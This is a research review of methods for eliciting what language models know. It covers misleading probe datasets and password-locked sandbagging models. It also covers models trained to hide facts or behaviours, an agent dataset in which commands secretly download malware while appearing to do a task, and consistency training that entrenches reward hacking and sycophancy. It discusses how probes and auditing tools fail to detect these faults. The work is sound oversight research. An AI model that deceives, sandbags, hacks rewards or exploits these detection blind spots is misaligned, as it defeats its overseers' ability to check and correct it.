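
With the overall average, the sign of the result depends on the word. With separate averages, it depends on the review.

A user won't know which distractions are in the data, so cluster normalisation has to find the groups itself. It averages the two activations in each pair and clusters the averages. Every pair contains one true and one false version, so averaging should cancel the effect of truth, and the clusters should reflect other features. The method then normalises each cluster separately and trains the probe as usual.

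On Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 with random words and from 0.56 to 0.77 with Alice's stated opinion, still below the ceilings of 0.94 and 0.85. A PCA-based method improved from 0.51 to 0.81 with random words but only from 0.68 to 0.69 with Alice's opinion.

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the experiment with Alice's unstated opinion about companies. None of their probes tracked her opinion, although the prompt lowered Mistral's own accuracy on companies from 96% to 39% when they asked it directly. They suspect that model size explains the difference, since Mistral has a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters and may represent Alice's attitude less clearly. If so, a dataset that misleads probes on one model may be harmless on another, and testers have to repeat the test as models grow. The result is also a success for elicitation, because the probes found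 answers that the model no longer gave.

Cluster normalisation did not reduce sensitivity to the prompt. On a set of true and false claims, CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 with one that introduced a careful professor, and cluster normalisation changed neither score by more than a point. A supervised probe scored 0.81 with both prompts. In a later test on maths problems where a professor endorses one of the answers, Canavan and colleagues found that cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA.

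### A professor, politics and toxicity

That later test comes from the broadest study of misleading datasets so far, in which Canavan and colleagues tried many methods on three kinds of difficulty. Each method could use unlabelled examples of the hard task, labelled examples of an easy one, and a Llama 3.1 model that had only been pretrained, but no information about what made the training data misleading.

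The existing methods were CCS, PCA, bootstrapped few-shot prompting and an easy-to-hard probe trained on comparisons of two numbers. Three simple baselines showed how much each method gained: a prompt without examples, a prompt with randomly labelled examples, and a probe that points in a random direction. Two ceilings, a prompt with correctly labelled examples and a probe trained on the correct labels, had information that the other methods lacked.

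The team tested salient features on the model with 8 billion parameters. Each school maths problem from GSM8K came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the method had to judge whether the first solution presented was more correct than the second. The team made three altered versions of the dataset. In one, the prompt added that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. In another, a randomly chosen solution had extra punctuation, and in the third, a randomly chosen solution was in the past or future tense.

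Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the professor appeared. They stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the punctuation and within 2 with the tense. The researchers argue that agreement with a character is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This explanation is plausible but somewhat circular, because the main evidence for the difference in salience is the drop in accuracy itself. Laurito and colleagues define a salient feature as a direction along which the data vary a lot, and testers could measure that variation before running any elicitation method.

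The professor's answer also differs from the other distractions because it could be evidence about the correct answer. Outside this dataset, a professor is more likely to be right than wrong, so a model that can't solve the problem could sensibly rely on the professor's answer. A method that follows the professor may therefore be reporting the model's best guess given the prompt. This is still a problem for elicitation if the model had worked out the correct answer and the method reported the professor's instead.

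The other two datasets needed no planted text. LIAR contains political statements from a fact-checking website, with one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's predictions matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the predictions of all methods except the PCA ensembles still matched the leaning labels better.

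Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, gave a similar result. The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but most methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. Only bootstrapped prompting did clearly better on sexual explicitness.

Civil Comments is the cleaner of these two tests, because a model can judge explicitness from the comment alone. Judging a politician's claim about unemployment requires facts that a model with 8 billion parameters may never have learned. If the model lacks them, low accuracy on correctness reflects missing knowledge as well as poor elicitation. Even then, a method should give uncertain scores rather than sort the claims by party.

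### Training sets with few or no bad examples

Someone who wants to catch an AI running malicious commands will have plenty of harmless examples and few or no malicious ones. CCS should do badly on such data because of how it normalises activations. If every claim in the training set is false, every "Yes" version is a false statement and every "No" version is a true one. CCS subtracts each group's average activation, which then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No".

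On GSM8K, Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. When all the solutions were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected. But when all were incorrect, both methods did at least as well as with a balanced set. The paper calls this surprising and does not explain it. Perhaps the model represents some wrong solutions as more plausible than others, and these differences would remain after the subtraction. That can't fully explain the result, however, because correct solutions should vary in the same way.

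The second dataset, Ctrl-Z, is closer to real use. Each item is a sequence of ten commands that an AI agent ran on a computer, either to do its assigned task or to download and run a dummy malware file while appearing to do the task. A method must rank the safe sequences above the malicious ones. The researchers used two sizes of Llama and trained on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe.

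With 99% or 100% safe sequences, no method had an AUROC above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. It ranks malware surprisingly well for a probe trained only on which of two numbers is larger. Because it never sees the commands during training, their balance can't affect it. On the 8-billion-parameter model, though, it reached only 0.67, while CCS with a balanced training set could reach 0.75. A developer who had tested the probe only on the larger model would have overestimated its performance on the smaller one.

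Imbalance is only part of the problem here. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post about the same study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note that scores were already low with balanced data, which they attribute to salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths on average, so a probe that mainly detects length can't tell them apart.

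The dataset also contains a shortcut. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, because the security protocol in the original experiment sometimes replaced a suspicious command with one from the weaker model. A method could rank some sequences correctly by recognising the weaker model's style, so part of even these modest scores may be unrelated to malware.

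When the whole training set is safe, the supervised probe is a poor estimate of the best possible performance, because identical labels contain no information about the difference between safe and malicious examples. The easy-to-hard probe's score of 0.87 shows that the task is solvable for the larger model. For the smaller model, the 0.75 scored by CCS trained on balanced data is weaker evidence of the same.

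### Questions without a right answer

Some questions have no answer that a model could know. An elicitation method should give intermediate scores on these questions, so that a user can tell the model's guesses and opinions from its knowledge. To test this with the 70-billion-parameter model, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with normative political claims, such as a statement about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Correct solutions should score high, incorrect ones low, and political claims in between.

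AUROC on the maths problems doesn't measure whether the political scores stay in the middle, so the team added a measure called relative confidence. Let *G* be the scores on maths and *P* the scores on political claims, with averages μ_G and μ_P. Then

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

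The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two sets, and the numerator is the part of that variance due to differences among the maths scores. Suppose a method gives correct solutions a score of 1 and incorrect ones −1, in equal numbers. If half of the political claims score 0.2 and half −0.2, relative confidence is 0.5/0.52, or 96%. It drops to 50% if the claims score 1 and −1, like the solutions. If the claims score 1.8 and 2.2, it is only 33%, because the method is mostly separating politics from maths.

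All unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods had a relative confidence below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths problems. When the two averages are equal, this means that the political scores are spread more than 80% as widely as the maths scores, so the method is nearly as confident about gun rights as about arithmetic.

The low figures have different causes. CCS separated the examples by dataset. Bootstrapped prompting did well on maths but treated political claims as ordinary facts. According to Canavan and colleagues, it ended up marking all the liberal claims as correct, perhaps because each round of answers reinforced a slight lean in the previous round.

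A supervised probe trained to output 0.5 for every political claim performed well on both measures, so the mixture can be solved with labels. But a probe could learn to output 0.5 whenever the text is about politics, so its success does not prove that the model represents its own uncertainty. The researchers acknowledge that mixing two such different kinds of text is unrealistic. A better test would use questions of one kind, only some of which the model can answer.

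### Ensembles and mixed training

Canavan and colleagues also tried to fix these failures. In one attempt, they trained a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on unlabelled hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on labelled easy ones. The CCS loss should find features that matter in the hard data, and the labels should rule out features other than truth.

The other idea was to combine many probes, in the hope that truth is a salient feature even if it isn't the most salient. The researchers took 128 or 256 random directions or principal components and added up their scores. In one version, they gave each new probe a weight of 1 if it agreed with the probes already in the ensemble on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. This stops the probes from cancelling each other out, but it doesn't favour truth over any other feature that many of the probes share.

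Another version weighted each probe according to its AUROC on the easy questions, giving a probe with 0.9 about 55 times the weight of one with 0.5. This uses the easy labels to select among features found in the hard data, but it works only if the same direction represents truth in both.

On LIAR, only the PCA ensembles avoided being misled by political leaning, but they were misled by toxicity on Civil Comments. On the mixture of maths and politics, an ensemble weighted by the easy questions ranked the maths solutions relatively poorly. Rescaling the probes to stop those with the widest spread of scores from dominating made the ensembles worse on the problems with the professor. No method, old or new, did well on all three kinds of difficulty, and without labels, no one could have known in advance that PCA ensembles would help on one dataset and not on another.

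### Setting truth against the distraction

When a distraction is unrelated to truth, a probe that follows it scores about 0.5, the same as a probe that has learned nothing. Von Klinski and colleagues made failures easier to diagnose by building datasets in which the distraction always points away from the truth, so a probe that follows it scores near 0.

Three tests each separate truth from a property that usually goes with it. In the likelihood test, the prompt contains examples of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model assigns a higher probability to a false answer than to a true one. In the belief test, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so. In the compliance test, a formatting instruction requires brackets, and only the wrong answer uses them.

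The probes came from earlier work, and researchers had trained them on labelled examples of other tasks, so the tests are closer to easy-to-hard generalisation than to unsupervised elicitation. These are the AUROCs of five of them on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe was trained on | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
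| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one test, and all but the last in the table scored below 0.5 on compliance. Even the probe that scored 0.032 may respond to truth. If it responds more strongly to compliance, it will rank almost every pair backwards on that test and still do well on ordinary questions, where truth and compliance agree.

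The same study shows how easily a test can be too lenient. When models answered questions normally and then as flat-earthers, astrologers and other deluded characters, most of the earlier probes separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94. But every false answer followed a prompt describing a deluded character, and every true one followed a prompt for a helpful assistant, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting which kind of prompt was used.

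von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt. The probe trained on "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328, while the one trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt barely changed (0.906 to 0.901). That second probe's training data already had the property that the new test required, since the prompt alone could not predict the label.

### Where the correct labels come in

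Testers need correct labels to score a method and to compute a ceiling. A ceiling shows that a case is solvable, but it may overstate what the model knew beforehand. Shrivastava and colleagues found that fine-tuning on more than ten times as many correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 points on two datasets, while the unsupervised methods mostly did not improve. They think the larger training runs taught the models something new. An elicitation method can't be expected to reach a ceiling that depends on newly taught knowledge.

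Labels can also leak into the choice of layer. Canavan and colleagues read the activations at whichever layer gave CCS its best results on the unmodified GSM8K problems, which can't be found without knowing the answers. This choice raises CCS's score on the unmodified problems, so it may exaggerate how much CCS loses when the professor appears. It may also put the other probes at a disadvantage, because their best layer could be different. Von Klinski and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by choosing each probe's layer on held-out data from its own training set.

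The choice of sign is a more serious leak. Canavan and colleagues reversed the scores of CCS and PCA whenever that raised the AUROC. If each probe's sign were chosen separately for the compliance test, the first four scores in the table above would become 0.895, 0.968, 0.859 and 0.954, and four clear failures would look like successes. The failures are visible because von Klinski and colleagues kept the signs fixed.

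In the test with the professor, choosing the probe's sign hides little, because the professor is right half the time and a probe that follows the professor scores about 0.5 with either sign. Choosing the sign is most likely to mislead when the distraction is negatively correlated with the truth, as it would be in a set of questions that most people get wrong.

A probe's sign can be set without hiding such failures. In the experiment with Alice's unstated opinion, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* used labels to set the sign only on topics other than companies, then kept that sign for the companies. A probe that tracked Alice's opinion therefore scored close to zero on companies. A blue team could likewise set the sign using labels on easy questions. The easy-to-hard probe already gets its sign from its easy labels, so this leak did not inflate its score of 0.87 on the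 malicious commands.

Choosing the sign can only raise a method's score, so the failures Canavan and colleagues report would be at least as bad without it. For the same reason, their positive results for unsupervised probes, such as the high scores after training only on incorrect maths solutions, are less certain.

This study had no separate red team. Canavan and colleagues built the datasets, chose the methods and ran them. They knew how CCS normalises activations when they designed the imbalanced training sets. They were also the blue team for the ensembles and reported their failures. But the people who developed CCS and cluster normalisation had no chance to adapt their methods. The study also left out fine-tuning and used bootstrapped prompting instead of the much slower ICM. The datasets are public, so designers can now adapt their methods to them, which will make a high score harder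 to interpret.

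## Models trained to mislead

Misleading datasets test elicitation methods on ordinary models, but elicitation matters most when training has taught a model to give answers that differ from what it represents internally. Natural examples of this are hard to study. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, note that researchers know of only a few cases where a model could do a task but didn't do it when asked. And when an ordinary model gets a question wrong, testers often can't tell whether it had the right answer. A red team can avoid both problems by deliberately training a fault into a model.

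The red team usually starts with an ordinary model and fine-tunes it on examples of the fault. Often the fault should appear only when the prompt contains a certain cue, so the red team checks that the model shows the fault with the cue and behaves normally without it. The blue team then applies its method, and the testers measure how much of the truth the method recovers or how much of the fault is left.

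### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used this recipe to test probes. They fine-tuned eight open models separately on each of twelve sets of true/false questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice but makes a systematic error when it contains the name Bob. In addition problems with Bob in the prompt, for example, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it calls 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false. When asked whether a city is the capital of its region, it says yes if the city is the region's largest.

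The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. As in the game with the ally and the rival, the training labels don't determine whether a probe learns the truth or the answer the model is about to give. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, a probe has an AUROC near 1 if it learned the truth and near 0 if it learned to predict the model's output. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while some on later layers tracked Bob's answers. The researchers chose each probe's layer by its performance on prompts like those it was trained on, without using Bob's.

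To summarise the results, they measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers a probe recovers:

$$\text{recovered gap} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, a logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between the two. In a harder test, the researchers trained it only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap.

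The recovered gap becomes erratic when the floor and ceiling are close together. On the hard questions about capitals, they were 0.89 and 0.93, and CCS had a recovered gap of −6.68 even though its AUROC was roughly 0.6. Mallen and colleagues therefore averaged the AUROCs across datasets before computing the overall recovered gaps.

Both headline figures come from a probe that had correct labels for Alice's questions. CCS, an unsupervised method, recovered 66% of the gap overall and 54% in the harder test. When the researchers fitted CCS to all the data, including the unlabelled hard questions that an unsupervised method should be able to use, its score in the harder test fell to 15%. They still used correct labels to decide which end of the probe's scale meant "true".

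These models were also a fairly easy test, because they weren't trained to resist probes. Mallen and colleagues mention a harder case, a model that never tracks the truth but happens to be right on every question people can check. Its training data would include no honest character like Alice to learn from.

### Hidden capabilities and secrets

Greenblatt and colleagues applied the same design to hidden capabilities. Their password-locked models do a task well if the prompt contains a password and imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The blue team has to recover the good performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Fine-tuning on demonstrations that were often wrong recovered less of the performance, however many the team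 used.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that such models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning. Red teams have since built harder versions. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) includes a password-locked model trained further so that both its internal representations and its answers change when the password is missing.

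Researchers can also train models to hide facts. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. The most effective way to elicit the knowledge was to write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. Testers have to check separately whether a model trained to mislead still holds the belief it denies.

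### Can consistency training remove a fault?

UK AISI's question about adversarial starting points concerns a different use of label-free methods, where the method retrains the model and the test is whether the model's fault survives. The institute also warns in its agenda that some of these methods could cause misalignment. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, two of its researchers, Africa and Mani (2026), tried seven methods on models with four kinds of fault.

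- **Reward hacking:** the model exploits flaws in how a task is graded, for example by writing a program that only works on the known test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment:** after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.
- **Spurious correlation:** the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambience.
- **Sycophancy:** the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors. Its roughly 20 training examples contained only users who were right, but it learned to agree with anyone.

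Africa and Mani trained each fault into seven open models. They ran the training five times for each of the five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and once for each of the two with 70 billion, producing 27 constructed models per fault and 108 in total.

In five of the methods, the model generates new training labels. Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability under the model. Diverse decoding produces three answers by different procedures and uses a separate ranking model to select one. Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if the model gives an equivalent one in another format. Self-refinement prompts the model to improve its own draft, and self-rewarding prompts it to grade its answer and adds the grade to the text.

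The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one of which contains a cue that encourages the fault. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to respond to both prompts as it does to the one without the cue. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model's activations on both prompts to match those on the one without the cue.

A typical run starts with a Llama model that hacks its reward about 76% of the time. The model answers 500 new prompts three times each, and the method being tested keeps the most confident answer to each prompt. The researchers then fine-tune the model on those 500 answers and measure reward hacking again. The seven methods in the study are related to ICM, the algorithm that prompted the institute's question, but ICM itself is not tested.

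These are the shares of runs in which the fault became less common:

| Fault | Average rate before | All seven methods | Five label-generating methods | ACT and BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | 111 of 175 (63%) | 72 of 135 (53%) | 39 of 40 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 115 of 160 (72%) | 77 of 120 (64%) | 38 of 40 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | 86 of 173 (50%) | 66 of 133 (50%) | 20 of 40 |
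| Sycophancy | 78% | 43 of 174 (25%) | 34 of 134 (25%) | 9 of 40 |

The paper gives the total as 602 runs, but its table of results by fault adds up to 682. The smaller total apparently counts ACT and BCT as 80 runs together, although they had 80 each.

The clearest result in the study is that the methods usually made sycophancy worse. Reward hacking fell in 63% of runs, but that figure depends heavily on ACT and BCT. With the other five methods, it fell in barely more than half. Spurious correlation fell in 50% of runs overall, but BCT and ACT had opposite effects. BCT reduced it in 14 of 20 runs and ACT in only 6. The significance tests treat all the runs as independent, although up to seven of them start from the same constructed model. That probably doesn't matter for sycophancy, but it weakens the evidence that the methods reduce reward hacking.

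Counting runs also doesn't show how large the changes were. Africa and Mani chose this measure because the changes varied so much from run to run. With the label-generating methods on the smaller models, emergent misalignment fell by an average of only 1.8 percentage points and reward hacking by 9.1, while sycophancy rose by 4.2.

ACT and BCT had much larger effects, reducing reward hacking by 55 and 49 points. But the models they produced scored only 28% and 26% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. Models produced by the other methods scored about 52%. Some of the ACT and BCT models may have stopped hacking because they could no longer do most tasks. However, the paper's breakdown of MMLU scores by base model doesn't match these averages, so it is hard to know how much the training damaged the models.

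Earlier studies had found that ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the conflict to the models' starting points. The earlier studies used ordinary models, whose answers without the cue were mostly honest, so copying those answers to prompts with the cue helped. A model that is already sycophantic gives bad answers to both prompts, and making them consistent spreads the fault. This suggests that consistency training won't repair a model that starts out adversarial.

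The results also depended on the model. On Llama 8B, the label-generating methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the version that had only been pretrained, but hardly changed it in the version trained to follow instructions. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Ten runs on two closely related models are too few to establish a trend with size, but they show that success on a small model may not carry over to a larger one.

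### When selecting answers amplifies a fault

Africa and Mani derive a condition under which choosing between answers makes a fault more common. Suppose a method draws *k* independent answers to a prompt, gives each a score *S* (such as its log-probability), and keeps the answer with the highest score, *S*_max. Let η(*s*) be the probability that an answer with score *s* has the fault. Once we know an answer's score, learning that the method chose it tells us nothing more about whether it is faulty. Therefore

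$$P(\text{chosen answer is faulty}) = \mathbb{E}[\eta(S_{\max})], \qquad P(\text{random answer is faulty}) = \mathbb{E}[\eta(S)]$$

The highest of *k* scores is below a threshold *t* only if all *k* scores are, so

$$P(S_{\max} \le t) = P(S \le t)^k \le P(S \le t)$$

Selection thus shifts the scores upwards, and a larger *k* shifts them further. If η never decreases as the score rises, the chosen answers are faulty at least as often as random ones, and increasing *k* never lowers the fault rate. If η never increases as the score rises, selection lowers the fault rate or leaves it unchanged. If η is flat, selection does not change the fault rate.

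For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a low score and 20% of those are faulty, while the other half get a high score and 40% of those are faulty. A random answer is faulty 30% of the time. With *k* = 3, at least one answer gets a high score with probability 7/8, so the chosen answer is faulty with probability 7/8 × 40% + 1/8 × 20% = 37.5%.

The paper states the condition as "if and only if" but proves only the "if" direction. Selection can amplify a fault even when η falls over part of the score range. If low, middle and high scores are equally common and have fault rates of 20%, 10% and 60%, choosing the best of three raises the rate from 30% to about 46%. The result covers only the answers that go into the new training set and doesn't predict how the model will behave after training on them.

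### Evidence for another cause

Selection does not appear to explain the experimental results, because an answer's score was only weakly related to whether it was faulty. When Africa and Mani sorted answers into ten groups by score, the fault rate usually varied by less than 10 percentage points between groups. For diverse decoding on a 70-billion-parameter model with reward hacking, it ranged from 47% to 56%. Choosing by score could therefore change the rate among selected answers by no more than about nine points, but reward hacking rose by an average of 23 points across the 70-billion-parameter runs.

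They also varied the number of candidates on Llama 8B. With self-rewarding, one candidate reduced reward hacking by 22%, while eight had no effect. Diverse decoding reduced it with one candidate and increased it with two or four. Selection can't explain the reductions with one candidate, because there was nothing to choose between. The sizes of the effects are less certain than the pattern, because the paper gives a starting rate of reward hacking of 23% for this experiment but about 76% for the same model elsewhere.

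The greedy self-training control has no scoring or selection. The model writes one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next word, and the researchers fine-tune it on those answers. Over 20 runs per fault, reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as with the consistency methods. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause of the improvement is a shift in the distribution of the training text. The new answers differ as a group from what the model would normally write, and training on them changes its behaviour whether or not anyone selected the best ones. The evidence is indirect, and they say a complete causal account is still missing.

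The researchers attribute the increase in sycophancy to selection and scoring because the average rate fell by 0.7 points in the control but rose with most of the consistency methods.

Sycophancy fell in only 30% of the control's runs, though, so by that measure the control looks much like the other methods. Among the five label-generating methods, self-refinement and self-rewarding increased sycophancy the most on average, by 7.8 and 6.0 points. Neither chose between candidates in the main experiments. Diverse decoding, which did, reduced sycophancy slightly.

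Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. In their view, sycophancy is coherent because agreeing with the user is a simple strategy that works everywhere, while reward hacking is brittle because the hacks differ from task to task. They report that training labels generated by an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But the reward-hacking labels may have differed more just because programs vary more than short confirmations do. The paper also suggests that reward hacking rose in the largest models because they hack more coherently. Without a measure of coherence taken before training, this explanation can fit almost any result.

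The study covers only faults that are easy to train in. Africa and Mani excluded runs in which the fault failed to take hold, and dropped a fifth fault after fewer than five of 25 attempts succeeded. Excluding these runs makes sense because they contain no fault to remove, but it may make the methods look slightly better than they are. Some models will pass the check for the fault because they scored high by chance, and their next score will tend to be lower whatever the training does.

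They also didn't test scheming, where a model deliberately hides its aims, but they expect it to be a coherent fault. If they are right, consistency training would tend to strengthen scheming, which is the fault that most worries people who work on elicitation.

### The training recipe changes the difficulty

Two models trained to have the same fault can be very different tests of a method. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AuditBench* by varying how they trained the models. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The task was to discover the behaviour, which is broader than recovering a true answer, but the models come from the same kind of training.

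The team instilled each behaviour in two ways. Some models were trained on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, and others were trained on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the team added one of two kinds of training against confession. The milder kind fine-tuned the model on conversations with the confessions edited out. The stronger kind, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of instilling them and the two kinds of training against confession gave 56 models. All of them showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

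An AI agent then questioned each model using various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Averaged over the tools, at least one guess was right in 51.3% of audits of the document-trained models with the milder training against confession, and in 22.2% of audits of the models trained on conversations and then with KTO.

The recipe also changed which tools looked useful. One tool has the model continue many pieces of raw text, outside the chat format. The agent succeeded in 86.6% of audits of the easiest group with this tool, perhaps because those models had learned their behaviour from documents. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent do worse.

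Constructed models may be easier to audit than natural ones because narrow training leaves traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 constructed models with those of the models they came from. The differences can reveal what the extra training was about. An auditor needs access to the earlier model to make this comparison, and it may not work if a fault developed gradually during ordinary training.

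Other side effects can make a fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 released models that follow a hidden rule, for example when deciding whether to buy a car, using pairs of better and worse answers instead of the original target answers. The released models scored only 86% as high as the original model on conversation quality, and retraining recovered much of the loss. The logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into words, tended to get better at revealing a model's rule the more the model's general abilities improved. A tool's low score on a damaged model may therefore be due more to the damage than to the tool.

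A benign control with similar training helps to separate the fault from such side effects. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained a control for each of five constructed models. One constructed model omits safety warnings when told in the prompt that nobody will review its replies, while its control always gives them. Under ten prompting attacks, the constructed models and their controls showed the hidden behaviours at indistinguishable rates.

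The researchers then fine-tuned each constructed model and its control on blatant examples of the behaviour, without the cue, while updating only a small random share of the parameters. When they updated 5% of the parameters, every constructed model showed its behaviour more strongly than its control did. Neither model learned the behaviour when they updated too few parameters, and both learned it when they updated too many.

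The method also separated seven AuditBench models from an ordinary Qwen model, but that comparison is weaker. Kane and colleagues picked models whose behaviour was already fairly clear, and the ordinary model had none of the others' extra training.

They then tested the method on a fault that nobody had planted. An earlier search over many prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. The search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters produced 64% as many false claims as fine-tuning all of them, and neither of the other two behaviours. The auditor still has to supply examples of the suspected behaviour, so the method can't find a fault that nobody has thought of.

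## Checking that a constructed model still knows the truth

After a red team trains a model to say something false, checking that the model still knows the truth is much harder than checking that it says the false thing. Training may have changed what the model believes, or taught it to repeat a false answer automatically. An elicitation method that fails on such a model may have failed because there was no hidden knowledge to find.

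How much this matters depends on what the method is for. Elicitation recovers the answer itself. Lie detection judges a statement the model has already made, and a common definition of a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. Training could have had several effects on it:

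| State of the model | Is it lying? | Is there a truth to elicit? |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the sky is blue and says "green" to mislead | Yes | Yes |
| It says "green" by reflex, without registering that this is false | No | Yes, if "blue" is still stored |
| It is playing a character who says "green" | Debatable | Yes |
| It now believes the sky is green | No | No |

If a method recovers the truth from a constructed model, the model still knew it, unless the method has knowledge of its own. In the lie-detection contest described in EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, for example, a judge model used what it knew as a proxy for what the suspect model knew. Failures are harder to interpret, because the method may have fallen short or the model may no longer know the truth. On sets of true/false questions, the ceiling can show which. But when a model hides one secret, such as the user's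 gender, there is no set of labelled examples for computing a ceiling, so the red team needs other evidence.

### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus mainly on strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome.

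Much deceptive behaviour is not strategic in this sense. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player who bluffs is acting on a belief about what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications. It earned rewards for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. That could be a plan to fool the monitor or a habit of wording, and Smith and colleagues expect it is a habit. To find out, testers would have to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

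Role-play is another source of doubt. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model is a secret service agent and the president asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, which MASK would count as dishonest, but it also described the agent's posture and tone of voice, as if writing a story. Larger, newer models generally said they would be unlikely to meet such prompts in real use. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written them, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question may have made the model suspicious, so these guesses don't show what it assumed while answering the president.

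Prompts can also change what a model believes. Testers often ask a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and count a contradiction as a lie, which assumes that the model believes the same thing both times. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always got it to drop the MASK characters. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, but a model that was lying persistently could behave the same way.

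If a model treats the president's question as fiction, the facts about the breach are still in its prompt, where a probe might find them. A changed belief is a more serious problem for elicitation, because the truth may no longer be there to recover.

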